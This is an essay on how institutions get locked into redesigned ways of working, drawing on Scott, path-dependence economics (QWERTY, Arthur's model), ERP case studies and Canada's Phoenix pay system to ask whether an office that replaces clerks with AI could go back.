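Scott also argues that official order depends on unofficial know-how. *Notes on Seeing Like a State* (2017), a reader's summary of the book, gives the example of work-to-rule strikes, in which staff disrupt an organisation by doing exactly what its rules require. These strikes are good evidence that written procedures leave out something important, but they don't show that every unwritten habit is worth keeping.

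Scott does not oppose standard records, and accepts that they made public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. One example in the essay shows their value. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well for residents, but someone bleeding after a car crash is better off telling the ambulance "Route 77". Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, adds that Scott's planners often learn much of what they need for administrative purposes, partly by reshaping society so that they can. The disasters in Scott's book, such as Soviet collectivisation, had a further cause, which *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post about his argument, identifies as planners' overconfidence combined with authoritarian power. A benefits office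 whose applicants can appeal, vote and talk to journalists should discover its mistakes sooner than one whose applicants cannot.

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines how far AI changes this. Language models can combine information that no central office could previously bring together, such as paper files from a field office in Nebraska and statistics from Florida. This answers part of Scott's objection, since a central office could use more local detail. But designers train statistical models to do well on average, even when that makes them worse on rare cases, and a model may give no sign when it meets one. An official can rethink what the policy means when an odd case comes up, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with high confidence. Reviewers in the claims office see only claims with low confidence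 scores or large awards, so they might never see some of the strangest ones.

### When every log entry is correct

A hypothetical benefit claim shows how a decision can be wrong even when the record behind it is complete and accurate. A school cook earns £1,200 a month for ten months and nothing in July and August, an average of £1,000 a month over the year. The law bases the benefit on a person's usual earnings, which the designers of the claims system defined as the average of the last three months. That works for most applicants, but when the cook applies on 1 September, the system calculates usual earnings of £400 a month.

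The model reads the June payslip correctly as £1,200. Tax records confirm that figure and show no pay for July or August. The software calculates an average of £400, applies the current version of the rule and makes an award too small to need review. The model's confidence score is 99%. Every entry in the log is true, yet the office has understated the cook's usual monthly earnings by £600. If the benefit falls by 50p for each pound earned, the office overpays the cook by £300 a month, and by the time it reviews the case a year later, the cook owes £3,600.

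An auditor who compared the log with the rule would find nothing wrong. Rerunning the claim, with the same surname or a different one, would give the same answer. The cook has no reason to complain until told about the debt. In the old office, a clerk with a relative in a school kitchen might have noticed the problem, though many other clerks would have missed it. Now somebody has to check the award against something outside the log, such as the wording of the law or the cook's full-year earnings. Real benefit systems have made similar mistakes by averaging income. Once somebody notices the error, the office can search the log for other affected applicants, as it could with the warehouse claims.

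### Conditions for better control

Digital records improve control only if they are complete. Kleinberg and colleagues would require an organisation that uses a model trained to make one kind of decision to store the training data and the other materials that investigators need. The claims office would also have to keep each version of its rules and prompts, and a note of every decision that a person overrode. Storage could be expensive, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, American law required firms to record every transaction in a swaps market worth $400 trillion.

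Outsiders also need access to the records. Weber thought that bureaucracies keep far more secret than their work requires, and he called the "office secret" their own invention. Better records do not remove the motive for secrecy, and a software supplier with trade secrets has its own reason to withhold information.

Someone must then be able to interpret the records. Weber compared a politician dealing with trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and an outside auditor with a log of millions of entries is in much the same position. Software can search for patterns, but a person who knows both the law and the applicants' circumstances has to decide which patterns to look for. In the cook's case, that person would need to know that some people go unpaid every summer.

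The hardest condition to meet is measuring outcomes independently of the system. The office could draw claims at random and have experienced staff decide them from the beginning, phoning the applicants and not seeing the system's answer. If 2% of awards were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors more than a third of the time. With 150 claims, that chance falls to about 5%. At the old rate of 20 claims per clerk per week, checking 150 claims every month would occupy almost two clerks full time. Their salaries would be a small cost compared with the 37 the office saves, but the office has to find people who can still decide a claim without the software.

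## The case that institutions turn back when it pays

An organisation that loses money on a redesign has a reason to undo it. The bigger the loss, the more it can justify spending to go back, and the more a rival supplier or a consultant can earn by helping. People who hold this view therefore expect lasting lock-in to be rare.

The decision depends on whether the total gain from going back, over the years it would last, exceeds the switching cost. Suppose the redesigned claims office costs £400,000 a year more than the old one because it has to correct so many wrong awards, and rehiring and retraining clerks would cost £2 million. Ignoring interest, going back would pay for itself in five years. If the extra cost were only £100,000 a year, it would take 20 years, and the managers might sensibly keep the new office. The view therefore predicts that institutions will reverse mistakes that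 are expensive relative to the cost of switching back, and leave the rest in place.

The main challenge comes from economists who argue that an option can become hard to leave because so many others have chosen it, even if everyone would have been better off with something else.

### The keyboard and the theory of increasing returns

Their standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) tells its history. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early machine by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming. Mechanics at Remington, the manufacturer, then moved the R into the top row so that a salesman could impress customers by typing "TYPE WRITER" from that row alone. Other companies soon built machines without typebars, and some used a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these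 machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David gives three reasons. First, keyboards and typing skills had to match, so employers wanted machines that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that employers owned. Second, each new user made the layout cheaper for the next. Third, typists could not easily retrain, while manufacturers could rearrange keys at little cost, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Employers had little incentive to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. The claims office would have the same problem if it trained 37 new clerks and a neighbouring office could hire them away.

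Arthur (1989) turned this kind of story into a mathematical model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each takes whichever option offers the higher return at that moment.

Suppose option A pays an office 10 plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of A, while option B pays 12 plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of B. With equal numbers of adopters, B is better by 2. But the next office chooses A if 10 + 0.2a is greater than 12 + 0.2b, where a and b are the numbers of earlier adopters. This happens once A leads by more than 10. If nobody has adopted B yet, the choice looks like this:

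| Earlier adopters of A | A pays | B pays | Next office chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 15 | 13 | 12 | A |
| 100 | 30 | 12 | A |

A subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the 16th office to choose B, but the 101st office would need more than 18. Arthur therefore concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo lock-in.

If all offices had these payoffs and both options were available from the start, the first office and everyone after it would choose B. A therefore needs a head start to be adopted, perhaps because it went on sale a year earlier. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of Arthur's paper, describes another way A could be adopted, in which adopters have different preferences and arrive in random order.

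For example, suppose half the offices have the payoffs above, while the other half handle simpler claims and start with payoffs of 11 for A and 10 for B. Averaged over all offices, B is still better. At first each office chooses whichever option has the higher initial payoff for it, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice. Once A is 11 ahead or B is 6 ahead, every later office chooses the leader. A reaches its threshold first with probability 6/17, or about 35%. The option that is worse on average can therefore win even though every office chose what was best for it.

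### Suppliers, trained staff and auditors

For public offices, the 0.2 in the formula stands for the help that each adopter indirectly gives the others. Let A be claims processing by AI and B processing by clerks. Each office that chooses A gives software suppliers another customer, so they can spread the cost of connecting to the tax records across more offices. It trains a few more people to supervise such a system, and other offices can later hire them. It also gives auditors practice, and an auditor who has examined the logs of 40 such offices should need less time for the next one.

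Offices with clerks support each other in the same way. They share training courses, keep a pool of experienced staff in the region and give a publisher reason to update the manual. The last office with clerks would have to run its own training course. If these benefits depend on how many offices currently work each way, an office that moves from clerks to AI widens the gap between the two options by 0.4, because it adds 0.2 to the AI option and takes 0.2 from the clerk option.

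In Arthur's model, however, adopters keep what they chose, so it can explain why new offices choose what earlier ones did, but it needs switching costs to explain why an office that regrets its choice stays with it. Nobody has measured the 0.2 for claims offices, and if it were close to zero, B would win almost regardless of A's head start. David also warned that the keyboard story could not show how much of the economy works this way.

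### What Liebowitz and Margolis dispute

QWERTY is an example of harmful lock-in only if it is worse than rival keyboard layouts. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey. The experiments reportedly showed that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

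*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the flaws of the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout, and their speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists improved by 28% after further training on QWERTY. But the Navy report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Typists improve from one test to the next, so averaging hid some of the QWERTY group's progress. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, reportedly ran the experiment.

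A later test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluding that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their users' needs highly efficiently. QWERTY, the most famous example of lock-in, is therefore poor evidence for it, though lock-in could still occur elsewhere.

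In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that economists use "path dependence" for three different situations:

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The claims office picks one of two equally good suppliers and stays with it, because moving would cost money and gain nothing.
- Second-degree path dependence: a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when making it. The office redesigns its work on the best evidence available and learns what the phone calls were worth only after the clerks have left. Going back would now cost more than it would gain.
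- Third-degree path dependence: people choose or keep a worse option although they know of a better one that is worth the cost of reaching. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of mistake remediable.

They accept that harmless persistence and honest mistakes are common, but they think remediable mistakes are rare, because whoever notices one can usually profit by correcting it.

Suppose 20 offices all use A, and each gains 0.2 a year from every other office that uses the same option. Each receives 10 + 0.2 × 19, or 13.8 a year. If all of them moved to B, each would receive 15.8. But an office that moved alone would receive only 12, so nobody moves. If switching costs each office 5, they could recover it within two and a half years by moving together. A contractor could therefore offer all 20 a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, and keep part of the gain as a fee.

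Arthur's model excludes such deals because he assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that real technologies often have owners, who can subsidise early customers and recover the money from later ones. Their example is home video. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The first Betamax tapes held only an hour, too short for a film. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, and in 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States.

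Arthur suggested that VHS might have won through luck despite being worse, but this history better supports the view that a preferred product can overcome a head start. It is weaker evidence that institutions can go back to an earlier system, because many VHS buyers were probably buying their first recorder and had nothing to give up. The claims office would have to give up a system it already uses and rebuild its former workforce.

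### What remains of each argument

Railway gauges are another example of lock-in, one that doesn't depend on the keyboard. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. Existing railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too, because trains couldn't run through between lines with different gauges. Railways could solve this problem by converting together, but somebody had to organise and pay for it.

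In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) rejected the three-way classification because he considered it of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. In another paper on the dispute, he points out that measuring the cost of path dependence means comparing whole histories, including ones that never happened. For the claims office, the comparison would be with an office that had kept its clerks, and that office would also have changed in the meantime.

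Liebowitz and Margolis are right that people who allege harmful lock-in should name a better option and show that switching to it is worth the cost. But they count the cost of getting everyone to agree as part of the cost of switching, so when agreement is too expensive, they conclude that no feasible alternative exists and that the market has not failed. By this standard, few lasting arrangements count as mistakes. An office that regrets its redesign but cannot afford to undo it is still locked in, even if its managers made no error that anyone could correct.

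Their argument is also stronger for replacing one AI system with another than for returning the work to people. A rival software company can offer the claims office a discount because it expects years of fees, but nobody owns the old way of working, so nobody can sell it. Employment agencies and unions have an interest in bringing clerks back, though an agency that trained 37 of them would risk losing them, as any other employer would.

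The people who lose from a redesign may also not be the people who decide whether to keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis judge efficiency by adding up everyone's gains and losses, while a manager mainly sees those that affect the budget. If the redesigned office underpays applicants by £1.5 million a year and nobody appeals, the error looks like a saving. Benefit applicants can't go elsewhere, as customers of a bad insurer can. Their losses give the office a reason to change course only if appeals, lawsuits, newspapers or elections bring the problem to its managers' attention.

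### Does slow adoption leave time to correct mistakes?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a different reason to expect correction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from changing organisations to use them. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations change slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed far worse in hospitals than its developer had reported. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to learn from such failures. They also expect many firms to find that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

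Arthur's model helps show why slow adoption could matter. While A's lead is below 10, the next office still chooses B, so early evidence that A works badly can change the outcome without a large subsidy. Once A leads by 100, most offices can no longer act on the same evidence at low cost.

In a follow-up guide later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor kept their thesis but stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Official statistics for 2026 mostly support them on the speed of organisational change, since only a minority of organisations have thoroughly redesigned their work. The thesis fits less well for the heaviest users, such as Anthropic and the organisations McKinsey calls "high performers", whose work has changed much faster.

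A single institution can also change quickly when adoption across the economy is slow. Even if most benefits offices take 20 years to redesign their work, one office can dismiss its clerks in six months. If this fails, other offices may learn from it, but that office still has to find new clerks. If organisations take years to adapt to AI, they may also take years to adapt to working without it, and an office in trouble cannot always wait that long.

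### Why keeping the system does not prove lock-in

An organisation may stay with AI simply because AI remains cheaper. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive this from a model in which an organisation gives each task to the cheapest available worker, human or AI. The cost of a worker is C + λR, where C is the direct cost, R is the risk of failure and λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk. For an AI system, the risk includes errors, legal trouble and reputational damage.

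Suppose a clerk can decide a claim for £30, and the office adds £5 for risk. An AI system costs £4 a claim, and the office adds £16 for risk. The total is £35 for a clerk and £20 for AI, so the office gives all the claims to AI. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the office will have no reason to go back to clerks if the total cost of AI never rises, the total cost of clerks stays the same, no rule requires human involvement, and switching costs are negligible. They call a version of this result "Irreversibility of Automation", although nothing in the model prevents the office from going back.

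A lack of reversals is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. But real organisations may not meet the model's assumptions, so the result does not show that they keep using AI for good reasons. In the model, a completed task is equally valuable whether a person or an AI does it, so a wrong award matters only to the extent that the office counts it as a risk. Banerjee and colleagues say that higher AI risk, new regulation or better-trained people could each make it worthwhile to turn back. They do not test the model on data from firms.

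The assumption about the cost of clerks matters most here. Suppose a court ruling raises the total cost of AI to £40 a claim. Clerks would now be cheaper if they still cost £35 a claim. But the office has trained nobody for five years, so a clerk's decision costs £50 once recruitment and training are included. The office keeps the AI system because it is cheaper, as it was before the ruling, but now the office is locked in, because it would have gone back to clerks if it had kept them.

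Current costs alone don't show whether an institution keeps using AI because it prefers to or because it can't afford to go back. A researcher could compare offices that kept some clerks with similar offices that kept none, and see which returned to human decisions after the same rise in the cost of AI. Some employers have rehired people they had replaced with AI, which shows that some institutions can go back, but not how many others wanted to and couldn't afford it.

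Organisations also need to notice their losses before they can respond to them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to argue that people can each benefit from relying on AI while together lowering the standard of knowledge they all depend on. For example, each of the three reviewers in the claims office saves time by approving claims without checking them. If all three do so, nobody knows how often the system is wrong. Hila thinks such habits can change, because people who see enough errors adjust how they use AI. But reviewers cannot react to errors they never see, such as the underpaid rent claims the system approved with high confidence.

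### Using AI to rebuild what an organisation gave up

AI may also make it easier to go back. An organisation that wants to restore an old process may still have the old program but not its source code, the readable instructions that programmers need to change it. Recovering source code from a finished program, known as decompilation, used to be slow work for specialists, and volunteer teams needed years to do it for a single video game. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to decompile commercial games, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The organisers of the community's website, decomp.dev, closed it because they felt that AI had broken the social side of the work.

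TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that games suit AI agents well because an agent can rebuild part of the program, automatically compare the result with the original, and try again until they match. The claims office could use the same method if it had kept a working copy of its old software. It could also run thousands of old claims through the rebuilt version to check that the awards are the same. AI could then help update the rules to current law, but someone who knows the law would have to check the changes.

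This would make a return cheaper but would not recover everything. The old software never contained the clerks' reasons for phoning an applicant, so an agent cannot extract them. The match with the original also shows only that the office has recovered the old program, including its mistakes. Games are also easier to work on, because a hobbyist can use a copy at home. A benefits program may depend on databases that no longer exist, and its supplier may object to the copying.

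The same tools could help the office replace one AI supplier with another by converting its records and rewriting the connections between systems. That would weaken one form of lock-in, even if bringing back the clerks remained expensive. But the tools would also make further redesign cheaper, so organisations with lower switching costs would not necessarily return to human work.

### Organisations that get stuck before full adoption

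Lock-in can also keep organisations from adopting AI fully. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models a health service that introduces AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. Each doctor can reject the tool, use it only for paperwork, or reorganise fully around it. Using it for paperwork saves time, but the larger benefit comes only if enough doctors also change their appointment schedules, so that booking systems and other staff can adapt.

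In an example with invented numbers, using the scribe for paperwork saves a doctor time worth 3 and costs 1 in effort, for a net gain of 2. Reorganising fully saves time worth 2 and costs 5, because the rest of the clinic still runs on the old schedule, so a doctor who does this alone loses 3. If enough colleagues join in, each doctor who reorganises also receives 8 from the improved clinic and gains 5 overall. Everyone would prefer this to the gain of 2, but no doctor wants to go first. As in the example of the 20 offices, both outcomes are stable, and the clinic can stay in the worse one.

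Ercole adds two obstacles. Doctors may expect managers to keep the gains for the organisation, perhaps by filling the saved time with more patients, and colleagues may disapprove of those who reorganise. Individual bonuses would solve neither problem. Ercole recommends building trust first and then concentrating support on whole teams. These conclusions come from the structure of the model, not from measurements of how doctors behave.

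*The Architecture of AI Transformation* (Wolfe, Choe and Kidd, 2025) describes a similar problem in companies, which it calls "paradigmatic lock-in". Wolfe and colleagues argue that firms gain little from AI because they fit it into old ways of working, and cite a 2025 MIT report in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable effect on profits. That figure doesn't show that more redesign would have helped, because it could also mean that many AI projects were not worthwhile. The paper also describes the opposite problem, a gradual drift towards replacing staff. A customer-service chatbot starts by drafting replies for staff, then answers some enquiries alone, and may eventually replace a whole team. Each step improves efficiency, but the company may lose the team's knowledge without ever having planned to.

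The two kinds of lock-in can affect the same organisation at different times. In Ercole's model, reorganising becomes easier once enough of the clinic has changed, and it stays easier even if doctors later retreat to using the tool only for paperwork. Ercole's explanation is that people forget the old workflow once the new one has become normal. This forgetting makes it easier for a hospital to try adopting AI again after a failed attempt, but harder to go back to working without it.

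## What did enterprise software remove, and could it be undone?

Economic models can show how lock-in might arise, but enterprise software provides better evidence of what happens inside an office when its old procedures disappear. Many organisations have rebuilt their work around it since the early 1990s, and researchers have studied some of them closely. Enterprise software, or ERP (enterprise resource planning), is a packaged system, such as those of SAP and Oracle, that runs an organisation's pay, purchasing, stock and accounts on one set of standard processes. Davenport (1998), in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, explained that it appealed to managers who had struggled with incompatible systems because it promised to connect all the information in the company through a single product. SAP's sales rose from less than $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion by the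 time Davenport wrote.

### How a package changes the work

The modules of an ERP package share one database, so when a storekeeper records that a part has left the shelf, the company's accounts change too. This works only if everyone records the same facts in the same order, so the supplier builds a sequence of steps into the software. Buyers can adjust the package by filling in tables, for example with their approval limits and sites, which suppliers call configuration. Anything the tables don't allow for requires customisation, which means programmers change the code.

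A misfit is a gap between what the package can do and what the organisation needs. Suppose the claims office buys a package that allows one adult per claim, but the law lets two sisters who share a house claim jointly. The office could make the sisters claim separately, or it could pay programmers to add a second adult. If it did neither, a clerk could use a workaround, a way of getting work done outside or against the procedure built into a system, and enter one sister as the other's child. The sisters would get their money, but the database would wrongly list a 58-year-old woman as a child.

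Customising the package keeps costing money after the programmers finish, even though it seems the least harmful choice. Each new version the supplier releases may conflict with the buyer's changes, so somebody has to adapt and retest them. A change in one part of the package can also cause errors in another, because the parts share data. A buyer that stops upgrading to avoid this work eventually loses the supplier's support.

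### Thirteen manufacturers

*Learning to Implement Enterprise Systems* (Robey, Ross and Boudreau, 2000) used interviews to compare 13 North American manufacturing firms or divisions that had completed a major ERP installation, and to look for what helped or hindered the change. Interviewees said little about office politics and talked mostly about what staff had to learn, including the software and a new way of working.

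In earlier software projects, companies first decided how they wanted the work to change, but with ERP they first had to learn what the software allowed. This made existing know-how look like an obstacle. One company, which the researchers call HealthCo, hired college students because they had no old habits to unlearn. Another, IndusCo, had rewarded its line managers for good results however they achieved them. After installing ERP, it rewarded them for discipline instead of creativity.

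The companies reported more efficient supply chains and improved accounts, but also inaccurate data, missing reports, strained relations with customers and the loss of skilled people. These results give some support both to critics of redesign, who would expect such companies to lose useful judgement, and to defenders of standardisation, who would expect fewer managers to improve their own figures at other departments' expense. Most of the companies thought it was too early to judge the overall result.

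Eight of the companies installed the software first and left most of the redesign for later, while the other five tried to do both at once. Postponing the redesign gave staff less to learn at once, but some managers worried that their initial settings would limit later changes. Someone at AutoCo compared ERP to poured concrete, which is easy to mold at first and nearly impossible to change afterwards.

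EquipCo tried hardest to keep its old way of working. It ignored its consultants' warnings and rewrote parts of the package to match its existing processes. Eighteen months after installation, the system ran so badly that the company had to limit how many people used it at once. EquipCo also found that some of the processes it had paid to preserve were poor, so it had to change them and then customise the software again.

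The study is weaker evidence about reversal. The consulting firm Deloitte sponsored it and helped choose most of the companies, and all of them had finished installing the software, so the sample left out any that had given up. The comparison with concrete was one person's prediction. Seven of the 13 companies had bought ERP partly because they needed software that could handle dates after 1999, so their old systems had a limited future anyway. One company, ComputerCo, ran its old system alongside the new one for six to eight months. This gave staff time to learn and presumably gave the company a way back if the new system failed.

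### Workarounds in a train workshop

Companies often install enterprise resource planning (ERP) software to gain better control of their operations. Ignatiadis and Nandhakumar (2009), in *The Effect of ERP System Workarounds on Organizational Control*, argue that staff can weaken that control by bypassing the system's built-in checks. White (2023), in the research review *Workarounds in enterprise systems*, reports that their case study used 27 interviews in Britain.

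The doctoral thesis *ERP Use, Control and Drift* (Ignatiadis, 2007) describes many workarounds at Alstom, which maintained trains for British operators and managed the work with SAP. In a Manchester workshop, about ten people on different shifts shared one SAP terminal. Each had a personal login, but logging in and out took time, so whoever arrived first stayed logged in and the others used that account. The table shows how this and three other workarounds affected the company's records.

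| What the system required | What staff did | What the record then showed |
|---|---|---|
| Each person uses a personal login | Shared whichever login was open | One person doing several people's work |
| A part has a price before it leaves a site | Entered a price of one penny | A part worth almost nothing |
| Staff buy only from approved suppliers | Made their own supplier list, with a permission meant for transfers between sites | A purchase from a listed supplier |
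| Parts arrive before the customer gets an invoice for them | Sent an invoice written outside the system | No invoice |

Some of these workarounds let staff use sensible judgement. Alstom had good reason to bill a customer without waiting months for a late delivery, and the one-penny price let staff send out a part that a train needed. But the workarounds also hid what staff had done from anyone who relied on the database. The record would look the same whether a buyer chose an unapproved supplier because no one else had an urgent part or because the supplier was a relative. The manual invoices also created work for the finance department, which had to enter everything in SAP once the parts arrived and avoid billing the customer twice.

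The formal controls could produce false records too. When a storekeeper's stock count differed from the database, the finance department had to approve the correction. If approval didn't come within two counting periods, SAP no longer accepted the change, and the official figure stayed wrong.

Alstom also still depended on checks outside the software. Some purchasing staff could order up to £1,000 of goods a day without approval. This allowed them to spend £7,000 a week when they normally needed £2,000 to £3,000, so the company relied on trust and supervision to prevent waste. At the Wembley depot, an assistant finance manager could approve bills of any size, and compared the sales department's entries with a paper copy of what the customer had agreed to pay. If Alstom had removed that job because SAP already handled invoices, it would have lost a check that SAP did not perform.

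The workarounds reduced the benefit of SAP's controls, but the system was still an improvement. Before SAP, Alstom kept its repair orders on paper and archived them after a week, which made them hard to find. SAP kept them available and stopped staff from entering the same invoice twice.

White lists 11 studies of workarounds, most based on a few dozen interviews or fewer. All 11 found workarounds, which suggests that they are widespread, although researchers who study workarounds are likely to choose places where they expect to find some. The researchers rarely interviewed the people further along the process who had to rely on the altered records, so the studies can't establish whether workarounds prevented more errors than they caused.

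### Control and integration at Norsk Hydro

A company can also lose control because its systems are too tightly integrated. Hanseth, Ciborra and Braa argue in *The Control Devolution ERP and the Side-effects of Globalization* (2001) that ERP systems can speed up organisational drift, in which an organisation moves away from what its managers intended. They studied the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro, whose European fertiliser division had 72 sites.

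Hanseth and Braa's *Technology as traitor* traces the project to a fall in prices in 1992, after which managers tried to combine the division's national companies into one operation. Local managers saw no need for this, and nothing changed. The division then decided to install SAP everywhere, and this changed the organisation where the managers' plan had failed. For example, Norsk Hydro set up a company in Paris with no staff, through which its factories and sales offices traded with each other. It did so mainly because SAP would otherwise have had to handle a huge number of separate transactions.

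But the managers didn't get the uniform system they wanted. *The ERP paradox* (eight2late, 2011), a blog post that quotes the 2001 paper at length, reports that the first trial version needed three months of intensive support and that testing revealed more than 1,000 problems, each requiring a change to the system. Local staff knew how their own markets worked, so they took over much of the design, and each site ended up with its own version.

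Head office lost some control over the design, but local staff regained some, and they probably saved some useful practices that a uniform system would have removed. The sites still depended on one connected system, so a change to one part could require changes throughout. One upgrade made SAP unavailable for nine days.

Norsk Hydro also moved its computer support to an outside company with a help desk in Britain. Many employees who didn't speak English were reluctant to call, and those who called found it harder to solve a problem than they had with local support staff. Local technicians would probably have heard about small faults that employees were reluctant to report to a help desk abroad.

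The Norsk Hydro case shows how integration can create new dependencies, but it covers only one company, and the researchers did not measure how much control managers had before SAP. Hanseth and Braa concluded that the system had begun to hinder all organisational change, but they wrote while the company was still installing it.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government's replacement of its pay system provides much better evidence about reversal. In 2009, the government began to replace the 40-year-old software that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The project had a budget of 310 million Canadian dollars and was expected to save $70 million a year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The new system, Phoenix, was a customised version of PeopleSoft, a commercial package owned by Oracle,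 and did not use AI to make decisions.

Software accounted for $155 million of the budget. The government also planned to move pay work for 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It would eliminate about 1,200 pay advisor positions, held by specialists who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. The centre would have 550 positions, 460 of them for pay advisors, for a net cut of about 650. The other 55 departments kept their own advisors, who numbered about 800.

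Most of the expected savings depended on each advisor handling more employees' files. The government moved half of the 184,000 files to Miramichi before it introduced Phoenix, so the centre there first had to manage them with the old software.

| Stage | Files per advisor | Files that 460 advisors could handle |
|---|---|---|
| In the departments, before the move | 184 | 84,640 |
| Expected in Miramichi with the old software | 200 | 92,000 |
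| Actual in Miramichi with the old software, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Expected in Miramichi with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

Many experienced advisors had chosen not to move to Miramichi, and the Auditor General attributed the low figure largely to a lack of training and experience among the staff there. The centre would have needed more than 1,200 advisors, at 150 files each, to handle all 184,000. The executives in charge of Phoenix nevertheless kept the target of 400 files per advisor and the plan to transfer the remaining files.

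In 2012, IBM, which had the contract to help build the software, estimated that the work would cost $274 million. The executives had approval for $155 million and did not ask for more. Instead, they shortened the schedule, reduced testing, and removed or postponed more than 100 important functions. One of these functions processed retroactive pay, which an employee might be owed after filling in for a manager.

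The government had planned to try Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to pay everyone. In June 2015, the executives cancelled this pilot because the software had major defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. Auditors later examined 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch and found 30 missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed a test, and nobody had tested them again.

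Less than two weeks before the launch, the department responsible for Phoenix finished a limited contingency plan. It mostly covered a complete failure of the software, although it was at least as likely that the software would keep running and pay people the wrong amount. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix stayed in operation while staff fixed the problem. The plan did not specify who would do what, and the department never tested it.

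Phoenix went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 in April. About 30% of employees had an error in their pay that April, and 51% had one a year later. By the end of June 2017, overpayments and underpayments added up to more than $520 million, and the government had a backlog of over 494,500 requests to correct or change someone's pay.

### Why the government could not go back

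Switching Phoenix off would have stopped its errors, but also the pay of 290,000 people. Restoring the old way of working required the old software and the people who knew how to use it, and the government had begun to give up both before Phoenix paid anyone.

In January 2016, officials told the heads of other departments that they had too little money and too few pay advisors to keep the old system running if the launch was delayed. Beth Bell of IBM later told a Senate committee that the executives had refused to wait because the advisors had already received their notices, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). This is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The government cut the staff because it expected the software to work, then launched the faulty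 software partly because it had cut the staff.

The consulting company Gartner had recommended the safer approach of starting with a few departments that had simple pay rules and running Phoenix alongside the old system. Staff could then have compared the results and continued with the old system if Phoenix failed. But they would have had to keep two sets of records up to date, and the government had planned to save money by employing fewer staff. Gartner delivered its report 13 days before the launch, and the executives did not consider its advice.

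Returning to the old system would have become harder with every payday, because promotions, leave and job changes went into Phoenix and the old records fell further out of date. Copying Phoenix's records back would also have copied their errors.

In 2018, the Auditor General found that Phoenix had so far been less efficient and more expensive than the system it replaced. This is close to lock-in, because the government kept paying for a system it would probably not have chosen again. Returning to the old system would not have solved everything, since its software was already 40 years old.

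The view that institutions reverse course when it is worthwhile fits part of what happened next. The government decided to leave Phoenix, but only to move to a new product, Dayforce, and the process has been slow. In 2018, a Senate committee used the department's figures to estimate that Phoenix would lead to $2.2 billion in unplanned spending, equal to 31 years of the promised savings. Employees bore some of the losses through missing pay and demands to return overpayments. The three executives received no performance pay for the year, and the House committee was appalled to learn that they had faced no other consequence.

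*Modernizing the Pay System*, a 2026 audit by the Auditor General of Canada, reports that the Miramichi centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions on September 30, 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7% were more than six years old. The backlog had fallen from a peak of 447,080 within the previous two and a half years. The 2017 figure may not count exactly the same kinds of requests, so the two audits do not measure progress precisely.

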